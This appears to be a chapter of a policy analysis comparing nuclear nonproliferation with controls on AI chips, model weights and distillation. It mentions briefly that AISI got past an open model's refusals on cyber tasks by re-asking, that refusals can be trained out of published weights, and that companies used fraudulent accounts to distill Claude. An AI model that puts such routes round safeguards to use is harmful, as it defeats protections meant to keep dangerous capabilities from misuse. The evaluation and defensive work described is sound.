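Few states have built nuclear weapons even as nuclear knowledge has spread, which suggests that knowledge alone is not enough. In March 1963, when four countries had tested a bomb, President Kennedy warned that there could be 15 or 20 nuclear powers by the 1970s. That would have required at least 11 more countries to build one. By the end of the 1970s, probably only China, India and Israel had done so. South Africa, Pakistan and North Korea followed, and South Africa later gave up its weapons. That makes six new nuclear powers in more than sixty years, about one a decade, and nine nuclear-armed states today.

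Kennedy was warning governments of a danger so that they would act on it, and five years later they signed the NPT. A warning can look wrong afterwards because people heeded it, so the gap between 20 and nine doesn't show that he misread the situation. It does show that something other than ignorance has held countries back. Only nine countries have weapons now, so at least 11 of the 20 in Kemp's study worked on centrifuges and have none.

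Japan is the clearest example of a country that could build nuclear weapons but has not. It has excellent engineers and its own enrichment technology, and its Tokai plant alone had separated more than 860 significant quantities of plutonium by 2003. Carlson (2021) calls a state's ability to turn its civil plants to making weapons "nuclear latency", and mentions Japan and South Korea among the countries where people have publicly debated doing so. Japan looked into the idea decades ago but did not pursue it.

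A lack of material therefore cannot explain Japan's decision not to build nuclear weapons. Material control still matters, because inspectors watch the plutonium and would probably notice if the government took enough for an arsenal. That gives Japan's neighbours some reassurance and a reason not to build their own weapons.

The other common explanations are the treaty, alliances and a lack of demand. Across five countries, each explains some cases but not others.

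| Country | Able to make fissile material? | In the NPT? | Nuclear-armed ally? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| France | Yes | The treaty did not exist yet | Yes, the United States | Tested in 1960 |
| Japan | Yes | Yes | Yes, the United States | No weapon |
| Sweden | Probably | Yes | Not until it joined NATO in 2024 | Explored a weapon and stopped |
| Libya | No | Yes | No | Gave up in 2003 |
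| North Korea | Yes | Joined and later withdrew | Yes, China | Tested in 2006 |

Most observers give the Non-Proliferation Treaty the main credit for limiting the spread of nuclear weapons, according to Knox and Squassoni (2021). The treaty had 57 members at the end of 1970 and has 191 now. It had a remarkable success after the Soviet Union broke up, when Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan agreed to give up the Soviet warheads left on their territory. Jenkins counts only nine members known or suspected to have worked secretly on nuclear technology after joining.

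Governments choose whether to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty. India, Israel and Pakistan wanted weapons and stayed out, while many members would not have built a bomb anyway. Counting members therefore exaggerates what the treaty has achieved. The treaty also overlaps with material control, because it is the reason most countries accept IAEA inspectors.

Alliances have a similarly mixed record. American protection gives Japan much less reason to want its own bomb, and the threat of losing that protection discourages it from trying to build one. France was also an American ally but built a bomb because it did not want to depend on another country's weapons. Sweden gave up its weapons program even though it had no such protection.

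Kemp and Montgomery both emphasize demand for weapons. Kemp thinks that most capable countries are satisfied with knowing they could build a bomb, and would rather keep their trade and security ties than have one. Montgomery counts Japan, Sweden, Switzerland, Australia and West Germany among the countries that explored a weapon programme and seem to have lacked a strong enough motive to continue. He admits that motives are hard to study. It is easy to conclude that a country without a bomb never really wanted one, and nobody could prove that wrong.

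Whether a government wants a bomb also depends on how difficult and risky it would be to build one. A government that would build a bomb if it took three years and nobody noticed might decide against it if it took fifteen and brought sanctions or an air raid. Material control makes a bomb harder to build, the treaty and alliances give a government more to lose, and a country with few enemies will not accept that difficulty and risk. Because these factors work together, historians find it hard to judge how much each has limited the spread of nuclear weapons. It also means that restraint could weaken without any new leak of knowledge. *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2022) names Egypt, Saudi Arabia, Turkey and the United Arab Emirates as countries developing nuclear energy in unstable regions, where they may have reasons to want weapons.

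The political explanations don't apply to terrorist groups, which sign no treaties and have no allies or export trade to lose. Many such groups have probably never seriously wanted a nuclear weapon, but at least one did. In the early 1990s Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese sect that later released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway, bought land in Australia and looked for uranium there. It had plenty of money and had recruited trained scientists, but it never obtained any fissile material.

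## Computing hardware as the scarce material of AI

A company or government can have money and trained scientists, as Aum Shinrikyo did, and still fail to build a leading AI model because it cannot get enough chips. Developers make a model from data, algorithms (the procedures by which it learns) and computation. During training, thousands of specialised chips repeatedly adjust the model's weights, the numbers that determine what it does. People can copy data, algorithms and finished weights as files, but somebody has to manufacture and ship the chips.

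For this reason, *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) argues that governments can control computing hardware, meaning these chips and the data centres that house them, more easily than any other input to AI.

### From lithography machine to data centre

Making advanced chips requires lithography, which uses light to print circuit patterns on silicon wafers. The most advanced chips need extreme ultraviolet light, and only the Dutch company ASML makes machines that use it. The machines took decades and billions of dollars to develop. Some analysts think manufacturers could make high-end chips without these machines, though much less efficiently.

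Most AI chip companies design their chips and pay other companies to make them. In 2020 the Taiwanese company TSMC had about 90% of the market for making advanced chips to other companies' designs, and Samsung had the rest, according to Sastry and colleagues. They also say that Nvidia, an American designer, has over 90% of the market for data-centre graphics processors, the type of chip most developers use for AI. Buyers install the chips by the thousand in data centres, and a few large cloud companies rent out much of the capacity.

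Some of these shares are now out of date. The research institute Epoch AI reported that Broadcom shipped about 800,000 of Google's AI chips in the third quarter of 2026. Together, these chips had the computing power of 2 million H100s, which Nvidia introduced in 2022. Nvidia therefore has at least one very large competitor. But TSMC makes chips for both, so competition between designers has not removed the manufacturing bottleneck.

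The AI supply chain is still narrower than its nuclear counterpart. Belfield (2024) notes in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* that each dual-use good on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's list has 6 to 59 manufacturers, while many steps in the AI supply chain have one to three.

Regulators could also ignore nearly all of the world's chips, which go into products such as phones, cars and washing machines. Sastry and colleagues estimate that AI chips for data centres made up less than 1% of high-end chips in 2022 and roughly one in 400,000 of all chips.

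### The five tests

The tests that separated fissile material from weapon designs put chips, and the machines that make them, firmly on the side of material.

| Test | Advanced AI chips | Chip-making equipment |
|---|---|---|
| Can someone copy it without loss? | No | No |
| Can others make it independently? | Only with a suitable design and factory | Only after many years of development |
| Can the owner recall it once it is out? | Sometimes, if someone finds it | Partly, because the buyer needs the maker's parts and servicing |
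| Can an inspector count it? | Yes | Yes, easily |
| Is production slow and visible? | Yes | Yes |

Chips are in one way easier to count than plutonium, because they are separate objects and can carry serial numbers. If a data centre has received 10,000 chips, scrapped 200 and shipped none, it should hold 9,800, so an inspector who counts 9,799 knows that one is missing.

Stolen chips also lose their value faster than stolen uranium. Highly enriched uranium remains usable in a weapon however long it is stored, while a chip falls behind newer models within a few years. The older chip still runs, but how useful it is depends on what its owner wants to do with it.

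### The proposal to treat chips like enriched uranium

In an appendix, Sastry and colleagues compare the production chains for uranium and AI. Uranium goes from the mine to the enrichment plant. In AI, factories turn raw materials into chips, which developers use to train models below or above some level of capability. Both chains are slow and expensive, and outsiders could monitor them. In the appendix, the researchers suggest tracking chips from the factory to the data centre, and in the main text they discuss an international chip registry and compulsory reports from cloud companies. They describe many of these ideas as sketches, and they disagreed about which would be desirable.

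A year later, *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) turned the comparison into a policy proposal, saying that governments should "treat advanced AI chips like we treat enriched uranium". Dan Hendrycks is an AI safety researcher, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang then ran the data company Scale AI.

Under their plan, anyone selling high-end chips would apply for a licence that identified the chips, the buyer and any intended resale. Companies with good records could skip the application if they reported every later sale or move. Officials would visit data centres to check that the chips were still there, and tamper-evident cameras would monitor them between visits, much as in nuclear stores. Inspectors would also confirm that chips declared broken or obsolete were no longer in use.

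The plan is mainly meant to keep chips from terrorists and small pariah states. Hendrycks and colleagues rely on deterrence among the great powers, expecting each to threaten to sabotage any rival project it finds too dangerous. They hope China would guard its chips for the same reason Russia guards its uranium, since neither country gains if terrorists get such materials.

Their case depends on computation being the main source of AI capability. They cite a correlation of over 95% between the computation used to train models and the models' scores on standard tests. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because developers improved their algorithms over the same years in which they bought more chips, and a correlation cannot easily separate the two effects. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) describes this problem as common in the field. GPT-5 is a prominent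 counterexample. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), OpenAI probably trained it with less computation than GPT-4.5, and it does better on a range of tests.

### Where chips differ from uranium

A chip that has trained one model can start on the next the same day, whereas a bomb uses up its plutonium when it explodes. Sastry and colleagues concede that a chip is therefore more like a centrifuge than like uranium, and a data centre more like an enrichment plant. Inspectors can estimate how many bombs a state could make from the size of its plutonium stock, but counting chips shows them only how fast the owner can work, since a tenth as many chips can do the same training in ten times as long. This trade-off has a practical limit, because few developers would wait three years for a model that might be out of date when they finished it.

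Comparing AI chips with centrifuges is less encouraging than comparing them with uranium. Kemp argues that ordinary industry can now make basic centrifuges. Very few companies can make leading AI chips today, but if a dangerous capability stops needing those chips, countries with less advanced factories could supply the hardware it does need.

Chips also emit none of the radiation that port detectors can sometimes pick up from nuclear material and that inspectors use to identify and measure it. Supporters of hardware controls answer that one crate of chips is of little use for training a leading model. Belfield projects that by 2030 the largest training run could need tens of millions of H100-equivalents and 5 gigawatts of power, as much as a city of a million people. That much hardware could not be hidden in a tunnel like those at Isfahan.

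Hendrycks and colleagues say that satellites can easily detect undeclared data centres. The computer engineer Ansari is more cautious in the review *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). Infrared images can reveal the heat of a large data centre, but its power use alone cannot show whether it is training an AI model or simulating the climate. No published study has measured how often such monitoring would raise a false alarm.

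That uncertainty matters more for chips than for uranium because most AI chips do ordinary work. HEU has only a few civilian uses, so a government that acquires a lot of it will be expected to explain why, whereas a company with 50,000 AI chips may be running a chatbot. In cooperative data centres, software has recognised AI training with 95% accuracy from signs such as power use and network traffic. But Ansari points out that nobody has systematically tested it against operators who are trying to disguise their work.

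Chip controls would also have to cover the millions of chips already in private hands, whereas controls on fissile material began when only one country had any. Registering new chips is fairly simple, but finding the old ones would require owners to declare them or inspectors to search. The usual reply is that owners will replace old chips within a few years, and the registry would then cover most of the computing power that matters for leading models.

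### Controls built into the chip

Engineers can design chips, unlike uranium, to stop working under certain conditions. Hendrycks and colleagues propose several such controls. A chip could estimate its location from the time signals take to reach it from known places, accurate to within tens or hundreds of kilometres, which is enough to identify the country in most cases. It could also require regular permission from its supplier to keep running, or connect only to approved chips so that nobody could secretly assemble a large cluster. They think firmware updates could provide much of this, but they do not claim that it would stop every smuggler.

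It is less certain how soon such controls could work. Ansari sorted 20 proposed hardware mechanisms by technical readiness. Cloud companies' billing records are usable now because the companies already keep them. A meter on the chip that counts its operations would let inspectors check how much training somebody had done, but it still needs research and has no working prototype. Some chips already have performance counters, but their makers added them to help find faults, and an owner who controls the chip's software may be able to interfere with them.

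Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop full on-chip controls, and that enough of the new chips would come into use four years after that, for a total of five and a half to eight years. He warns that chip manufacturing may not stay so concentrated for that long, and once there are more suppliers, buyers could choose chips without the controls.

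He also thinks a chip that reveals tampering, as an IAEA seal does, would be enough if inspectors could visit it, so governments should not demand a tamper-proof one. Iran's uranium shows that a seal is of little use when inspectors can't check it.

### Export controls and smuggling

The United States began restricting exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022 and tightened the rules a year later. The rules cover chips above certain performance levels, as well as chip-making equipment, including ASML's most advanced machines. Ansari quotes Belfield, who describes the rules as the beginnings of a "de facto non-proliferation regime".

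American policy has since moved toward both tighter and looser controls. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that would have capped chip exports to most countries, and the Trump administration dropped it in May. That December President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its powerful H200 chip, but not its newest and best chips, to approved customers in China if the US government received a quarter of the revenue. In January 2026 the Commerce Department changed its licensing policy for chips like the H200 from a presumption of refusal to case-by-case review.

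Such a policy treats chips as a bargaining asset as well as a danger. Hendrycks and colleagues worry mainly about terrorists and want China's cooperation, whereas export controls are meant to slow China itself, which has its own chip industry and a strong incentive to expand it.

The export rules also depend on someone being able to check what happens to a chip after its sale. Ansari writes that officials would need to verify who is using the chips, detect their diversion through other countries, and stop restricted buyers from renting the same computing power over the internet. The rules themselves do not provide the means to do any of this.

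Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist, writing for the Center for a New American Security in 2025, estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a central estimate of 140,000. Inspectors could count chips far more exactly than plutonium, but nobody has the authority to count them. As a result, the best public estimate is uncertain by a factor of ten or more.

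Even the central figure of 140,000 chips is small compared with legitimate production. If all of them were H100s, they would equal about 7% of what Broadcom alone shipped in the third quarter of 2026. They would still be more than enough to train a large model, as the next calculation shows.

### The falling requirement

Controlling hardware works only while a dangerous model needs a lot of it. Better design can reduce the amount of fissile material a bomb needs, but only down to a minimum set by physics. No comparable minimum is known for AI. The computation needed to reach a given capability has fallen every year as developers have found better methods and data, a trend known as improving algorithmic efficiency.

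Take a model that needs 10^26 operations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros) to train. The US government used this figure as a reporting threshold from 2023 until President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Sastry and colleagues assume that an H100 can perform 990 trillion operations a second at its peak, that training uses about 30% of this, and that an H100 costs about $5.60 an hour to rent:

990 × 10^12 × 0.3 ≈ 3 × 10^14 useful operations a second

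10^26 ÷ (3 × 10^14) ≈ 3.4 × 10^11 seconds, or about 94 million hours of work for one chip

A developer who wanted to finish in 90 days would need about 43,000 chips and $520 million. The 140,000 smuggled chips could finish the same work in four weeks if one organisation had them all in one place. The table shows what the same capability would need after two years, at three published rates of improvement.

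| Yearly fall in computation needed | Operations after two years | H100s for a 90-day run | Rental cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10^26 | 43,000 | $520 million |
| 3 times | 1.1 × 10^25 | 4,800 | $58 million |
| 6 times | 2.8 × 10^24 | 1,200 | $15 million |
| 16 times | 3.9 × 10^23 | 170 | $2 million |

At 3 times a year, a job that needed one of the world's larger data centres would need only a modest one. At 16 times a year, a small company could do it. Chips also get cheaper. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that computation per dollar improves about 1.3 times a year, which would cut the costs in the last three rows by about another 40%.

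The third column gives a chip version of the IAEA's significant quantity. Inspectors can plan around the agency's figures for decades, but a significant quantity of chips would fall from 43,000 to between 170 and 4,800 in two years. To give the same assurance, inspectors would then have to watch many more and much smaller sites. Sastry and colleagues recommend reviewing thresholds at least once a year. But smaller sites are harder to find and more of them are doing something harmless, and more frequent reviews can't solve either problem.

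Falling computation requirements make the delay in developing on-chip controls more serious. Even if the computation needed to train a model of a given capability falls by a factor of only 3 a year, it would fall by a factor of about 400 over five and a half years and about 6,600 over eight. By the time the new chips were common, owners of old ones might be able to train the models that worry governments today.

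### How fast it falls

The rate of 3 times a year comes from a 2024 study summarised in Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress in language models*. The study compared 231 language models and found that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every 8 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. That is a factor of 2.8 a year, with a range of 1.8 to 5.3.

Ho and colleagues reached 6 times a year in December 2025. They combined the results of 38 tests into a single capability score and then assumed that

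capability = *k* × log(computation) + *b*

where *k* measures how much extra computation helps and *b* measures the quality of the algorithms. They estimated *k* at 0.168 from three generations of Llama, a family of models from Meta, and found that *b* rose by 0.297 a year among leading models. The computation needed for a fixed score therefore fell by a factor of e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168), or about 6, each year.

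The weak point is *k*, because two of the Llama generations imply a factor of 4 or 5 a year and the third implies 20. Ho and colleagues could not explain the difference. Their full range is 1 to 50, and at a factor of 1 the requirement would not fall.

The figure of 16 comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's (MIRI's) *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), also published that December. The paper takes a level of capability, finds the models that reached it with the least computation up to each date, and draws a line through them. The median rate across these lines is 16 times a year, and an average weighted by the author's judgement is 60. He expected a rate of 20 for the following year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 200. The institute campaigns for an international halt to advanced AI development, but a high rate is inconvenient for MIRI because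 it would make a halt harder to enforce.

Trend lines through so few models can give absurd results. GPT-5 appeared about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed about as well with a fifth of the computation. If that pace continued for a year, the computation needed for the same performance would fall by a factor of 5^12, or about 244 million. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives this example and calls the evidence in general "pretty shoddy". Its author, who also worked on the estimates of 3 and 6, guesses that the computation needed falls by a factor of 10 each year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50.

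A several-fold fall each year still seems likely, because different methods agree on the direction and the trend is long-standing. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) found that the computation needed to match a well-known image-recognition model fell by a factor of 44 between 2012 and 2019, or about 1.7 per year. Even at a factor of 2 per year, the low end of both 80% intervals, the number of chips needed would fall from 43,000 to about 11,000 after two years.

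The estimates may also mislead because, according to Epoch AI, much of the gain could come from better data, or from a few inventions that help large training runs far more than small ones. In one experiment, replacing an older type of model with the type now in general use cut the computation needed by a factor of 6.3 in a tiny run and 26 in a run 30 times larger. If most gains follow this pattern, a small group with a few hundred chips would benefit much less than the table suggests. But the experiment's runs were tiny compared with commercial ones, so the pattern might not hold at that scale.

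### Who is first and who follows

Supporters of hardware controls reasonably reply that the leaders keep increasing their computation. The computation used for the largest models has grown about fivefold a year, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. If two countries start at 10^26 operations, and export controls hold one there while the other grows at that pace, the leader will have 25 times as much computation after two years. Better algorithms do not close this gap if both countries have them, because they multiply what each can do by the same amount.

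With its hardware fixed, the follower can still reach the level the leader has just passed, but only once algorithms have improved 25-fold. That takes about 2.9 years if algorithms improve 3-fold each year, 1.8 years if they improve 6-fold and 1.2 years if they improve 16-fold. By then the leader has advanced further. Hardware controls may therefore determine who gets a capability first and how long their lead lasts, but they cannot stop others from getting it.

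Hardware may also help the leader find better algorithms. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* reports a review which found that the largest algorithmic advances needed a lot of computation to develop and test. A country short of chips could still copy such advances, but it would be less likely to make them. Followers can also train a small model on the answers of a leader's large one, a technique called distillation. This can save most of the computation, but it only works once somebody has built the large model.

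The value of a lead depends on the danger. In a contest between hackers and defenders, or between two armies, a two-year lead could be decisive. More chips also let a country run more copies of a model, so controls can limit how widely a rival uses a capability it already has. A model that could help someone make a dangerous pathogen is different, because one copy in the wrong hands may be enough, even if better models exist elsewhere. Sastry and colleagues accept that controls may only delay a capability's spread, and they want governments to use the time to build defences.

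Hardware controls work best against states and companies at the frontier, which need enormous, visible data centres, and will work worst against small groups that are content with the capabilities of a few years ago. This reverses the usual pattern in nuclear policy, where material control works better against terrorists than against states. Yet Hendrycks and colleagues most want to keep chips away from these small groups. Their plan also calls for protecting weights and for safeguards on the models themselves, and efforts to stop terrorists may soon have to rely mainly on those measures.

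Anyone who obtains the weights of a finished model can skip training (discussed in "Models, methods and skills as the copyable parts of AI").

People who support very strict controls recognise the problem. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, write that governments can see each other's AI projects because leading models need thousands of advanced chips, and that this could change. Belfield proposes a "Secure Chips Agreement", modelled on the NPT, under which only countries that accepted inspection of their AI industry could import the best chips. This bargain is attractive only while countries need those chips. Belfield says that large algorithmic improvements would make the case for the agreement much weaker.

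### The dispute over the nuclear analogy

Writers about AI have looked to nuclear history for lessons on more than hardware. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw such lessons, on subjects ranging from the secrecy of the 1940s to safety rules for power stations. Critics cited in the review object that nuclear weapons are a narrow military technology, while AI is useful almost everywhere. They add that private companies lead AI development, that the technology changes much faster than institutions do, and that governments disagree about how dangerous it is. After Hiroshima, governments had much less room to disagree about the danger of nuclear weapons.

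Hatz defends the analogy by arguing that most writers who use it do not need the two technologies to be alike. They borrow concepts such as deterrence, cite the bold plans of 1946 to make ambitious proposals respectable, and learn from nuclear policies that would fail if applied to AI. For example, many of the works she reviewed criticise the idea of an "IAEA for AI", and she counts this criticism as a benefit of the comparison.

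This is a reasonable defence of studying nuclear history, but it makes the analogy almost impossible to fault, because any similarity can be used to support a policy and any difference can be treated as a warning. It is less useful to an official deciding whether to license chips as governments license uranium, who needs to know which particular similarities hold. The chips' narrow supply chain and the ease of counting them both favour the comparison, but the amount of computing needed for a given AI capability is falling, which counts heavily against it.

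The nuclear comparison has proved most useful for verification. In a 2023 study of nuclear arms control, Mauricio Baker concluded that verifying an AI treaty could become about as manageable as verifying nuclear treaties if it focused on chips and if governments developed the methods in advance. Both are large conditions, and the slow progress of on-chip metering suggests that governments have not yet met the second.

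Hatz's review also draws a lesson about fairness. Boudreaux and colleagues argue in a 2025 study that the Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan because it seemed to preserve American dominance, and that the NPT became possible only when both superpowers felt vulnerable and wanted to stop other countries from getting nuclear weapons. China has similar reasons to distrust chip controls that the United States designed while trying to stay ahead of China.

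So far, American export controls resemble Groves's attempt to corner the world's uranium ore more than they resemble the NPT. In both cases, one country and a few allies tried to keep a rival short of something it needed, without any international inspection. The market shares of TSMC and ASML have the same weakness as Groves's figure of 97%, because they cover only current producers of advanced chips and machines and leave out those who could make them with enough time and money. Sastry and colleagues warn that export controls encourage other countries to build a supply chain without American parts, much as the ore policy left the Soviet Union to look for its own uranium.

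## Models, methods and skills as the copyable parts of AI

A developer with enough chips still needs training methods, data and engineers who know how to use them. Training produces a set of weights, which the developer can publish or keep on its own servers. Methods and data are information, so on most of the tests where chips resemble uranium, methods and data resemble weapon designs.

Model weights are hard to classify as either material or design. Like fissile material, they are hard to produce, because training a leading model takes tens of thousands of chips and several months. Once they exist, people can copy them as easily as a weapon drawing.

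### Weights as a file

Z.ai, a Chinese developer, released a model called GLM-5.4 in November 2026. It has about 750 billion weights, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*. If each weight takes up one byte, the whole model is 750 gigabytes and fits on a portable drive. A byte is eight bits, so a connection that carries 1 gigabit a second could send the file in

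750 × 8 ÷ 1 = 6,000 seconds

or 100 minutes.

The chips that run a model have to hold its weights in memory. An H100 has 80 gigabytes, so this model needs at least ten of them:

750 ÷ 80 ≈ 9.4

At the earlier rental price of $5.60 an hour per chip, that costs $56 an hour. Training a model with 10^26 operations costs about $520 million at the same price.

Few households own ten H100s, but many companies and universities do, and people can run smaller models at home. In August 2025, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reported that models small enough for a consumer graphics card matched the performance of leading models within a year.

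A leaked bomb design is useless without fissile material, but a leaked AI model's weights can be run on a computer that is already on the market. Someone who gets the weights has the product of another developer's chips, methods and skill.

Hardware still limits how much a thief can do with stolen models. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on a simulated attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the cost of one long attempt at about $46 for GLM-5.2, an earlier Z.ai model. Ten thousand attempts would cost about $460,000, which a government could easily afford but a small gang probably could not.

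The best-known leaks of AI models came from people with legitimate access. In March 2023 someone posted the weights of Meta's LLaMA online about a week after Meta began sharing them with researchers. In January 2024 a model from the French company Mistral appeared online, and Mistral blamed an employee of a customer that had early access. Neither company could get every copy back.

In one respect, weights are easier to guard than a weapon design. Klaus Fuchs could carry the principles of an implosion bomb out of Los Alamos in his head, but nobody can memorise 750 billion numbers. A thief has to move the file, and the owner can make that slow. If a company limited outgoing traffic from the servers that hold the weights to 1 megabit a second, sending out a 750-gigabyte file would take 69 days. In practice the limit would be looser, because a busy service has to send out far more than 1 megabit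 a second. Such limits delay a thief, as the barriers around a plutonium store do. Anthropic announced limits on outgoing traffic in May 2025.

In *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 study for the RAND Corporation, Sella Nevo and colleagues identified 38 kinds of attack. They judged that AI companies could not yet protect weights from the best efforts of the most capable governments.

### Access through a company's servers

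A company that keeps a model's weights private can still sell the model's answers. It can refuse customers, record what they ask, tighten its filters when someone finds a way round them, and withdraw the model. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China. CNA's *China's Z.ai says new model nears Anthropic's Mythos 5 in cyber-defence tests* reports that Anthropic also limits Mythos 5, a version of its Claude Fable 5 model without the cybersecurity safeguards, to vetted organisations.

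A developer that publishes its weights gives up these options permanently. It can train the model to refuse dangerous requests, but anyone with the weights can usually train the refusals away. When DeepSeek V4-Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, refused some of AISI's cyber tasks, AISI got past the refusals without retraining the model, by asking again a few times.

Server access is therefore the only part of AI besides hardware that an owner can take back. But customers keep the answers they have already received, and other developers can train on those answers.

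### Distillation

Distillation, or training a model on a stronger model's answers, does not require the stronger model's weights. In January 2025, DeepSeek reported training several smaller models on about 800,000 examples, most of them generated by its own model, R1. The smaller models became much better at mathematics and programming.

AI companies routinely distill their own models, but distilling another company's model is disputed. In January 2025 OpenAI told the *Financial Times* that it had seen some evidence of distillation by DeepSeek, but it published none. That September, in material accompanying a paper in *Nature*, DeepSeek replied that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models, though it accepted that the web pages used in training probably included text written by other companies' models.

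In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* accused three Chinese companies of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed about 150,000 of the exchanges to DeepSeek, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 13 million to MiniMax. MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of the model's release during its campaign.

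Banning accounts did not stop the companies, which bought access from resellers. One reseller ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and replaced those that Anthropic closed. Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) reports that some developers also buy records of other people's conversations with a model, which look like ordinary customer use to the company that runs it.

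By September, Anthropic's count had reached nearly 200 million exchanges. In July, Chow (2026) reported in *Trump tech official accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic* that the White House had accused Moonshot of distilling Claude Fable 5 on a large scale. According to Financial Express' *What is AI distillation*, three US security agencies issued a joint warning on 8 September, and China called the claims unfounded. Moonshot has attributed the performance of its Kimi K3 model to design changes.

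Anthropic can tell from its records who asked the questions, but not what the other company did with the answers. It also competes with the companies it accuses and supports controls on chip exports to China. The practice is not limited to Chinese companies. Tom's Hardware cites a report that the American company Thinking Machines used a Moonshot model, among others, to generate early training data.

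Better evidence may come from what happened when American companies made distillation harder. In late November, The Business Times carried a Reuters report that Z.ai's next flagship model was late, partly because of these safeguards. Moonshot had also slowed down and had begun distilling models from Google and Meta instead. The sources were anonymous, but they described the companies' own plans. If they are right, distillation had been saving these developers time, and safeguards can hinder it without stopping it.

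Distillation also needs chips. Suppose that each of Anthropic's 200 million exchanges contained 1,000 tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. That would be 200 billion tokens, whereas DeepSeek trained V3, the model on which it built R1, on 14.8 trillion:

0.2 ÷ 14.8 ≈ 1.4%

Copied answers on this scale cannot replace ordinary training, but they can substantially improve a model that somebody has already trained at great expense. DeepSeek needed only 800,000 examples to do this.

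### How far open models trail

Many developers publish their models' weights. Several groups have measured how long these open models take to match abilities that only closed models had at first.

For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, Epoch AI took the best open-weight model and looked for the last date on which the leading model of the time was not significantly better. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, counted back from an open model to the first publicly available closed model with the same score. Two government bodies, AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), ran their own tests. Barry gives the newest estimate for cyber tasks in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

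| Date | Source | Kind of ability | Open models behind by |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Epoch AI | General | 3 months |
| May 2026 | Epoch AI | General | 4 months |
| July 2026 | AISI | Cyber | 4 to 7 months |
| July 2026 | CAISI | General | 6 months |
| July 2026 | CAISI | Cyber | 4 months |
| October 2026 | Barry | Cyber | 6 to 7 months |
| December 2026 | Raschka | General | 3 months |

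The estimates agree fairly well but do not show a trend. AISI found that the cyber gap had narrowed from the 6 to 10 months it measured for most of 2025. Barry's later figure, which comes from different tests, is near the top of AISI's new range. Epoch AI's figure for May becomes six months if the open model has to score strictly higher than the closed one.

The lag also depends on when it is measured. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November, according to Raschka. By 3 December it was 93 days behind, because no better open model had come out in the 29 days since. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

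All these figures may be too low. Epoch AI notes that open models tend to do worse on private tests, perhaps because their developers tune them to public ones, and that leading companies do not always release their best models. Results also depend heavily on the test. Z.ai reported that GLM-5.3 slightly beat Mythos 5 at finding security flaws, by 84.5% to 83.8%, but scored only 54.4% to Mythos 5's 78.0% at turning flaws into working attacks. Nobody had independently verified these results when Z.ai announced them.

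A model that is half a year behind the leading models can still do damage. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had produced working attacks on six releases of the Firefox browser for roughly $1,000 each. The model worked from security fixes that the developers had published but not yet sent to users.

The lag is much shorter than the 1.2 to 2.9 years calculated earlier for a follower with fixed hardware. Chinese developers have not had fixed hardware, since they rent chips abroad, and they have been able to learn from other companies' papers, weights and answers.

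Most of the best open models come from a handful of Chinese companies, which could stop publishing them. Meta, which once published its leading models, has moved to a closed one. Moonshot and Alibaba have tightened the licences on their largest models, and developers now wait longer before they publish weights, according to @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に*, a Japanese summary of an analysis by the research firm RedMonk. If a few companies stopped publishing, open models could quickly fall further behind closed ones, even though no knowledge would have been lost.

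### Methods, data and engineering skill

Training methods have none of the properties that make nuclear material controllable. Leading American companies publish little about their methods, mostly for commercial reasons, but others have soon developed similar ones. In September 2024, OpenAI released an early version of o1, its first model trained to reason at length before answering, and said little about how it was trained. DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 130 days later, with a paper describing its own method.

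Methods also leak. In 2023 a hacker got into an internal OpenAI discussion forum and took details of the company's technology, the *New York Times* reported the next year. In 2024 American prosecutors charged a Google engineer with copying more than 500 confidential files about Google's AI data centres.

A good method can make an existing model more capable. Z.ai says it built GLM-5.3 on the same base model as GLM-5.2 and improved its cyber abilities with further training on longer and more varied tasks. An inspector who watched only for large new training runs might have missed the change.

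Some training data is public. Anyone can collect web pages, and the non-profit Common Crawl has done so for years and gives away the results. Customers' conversations, licensed archives and problems written by paid experts are harder to get, though a thief can copy them too. Developers need more data than they used to. Epoch AI found that in open models, the amount of training data for each weight in use had grown about threefold a year since 2022.

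Engineering skill is the part of AI most like the tacit knowledge of bomb designers. In 2022, Meta published a logbook of its attempt to match OpenAI's GPT-3. The run used 992 chips for about two months, and hardware failures forced the engineers to restart it by hand at least 35 times. Research papers usually leave out this kind of work.

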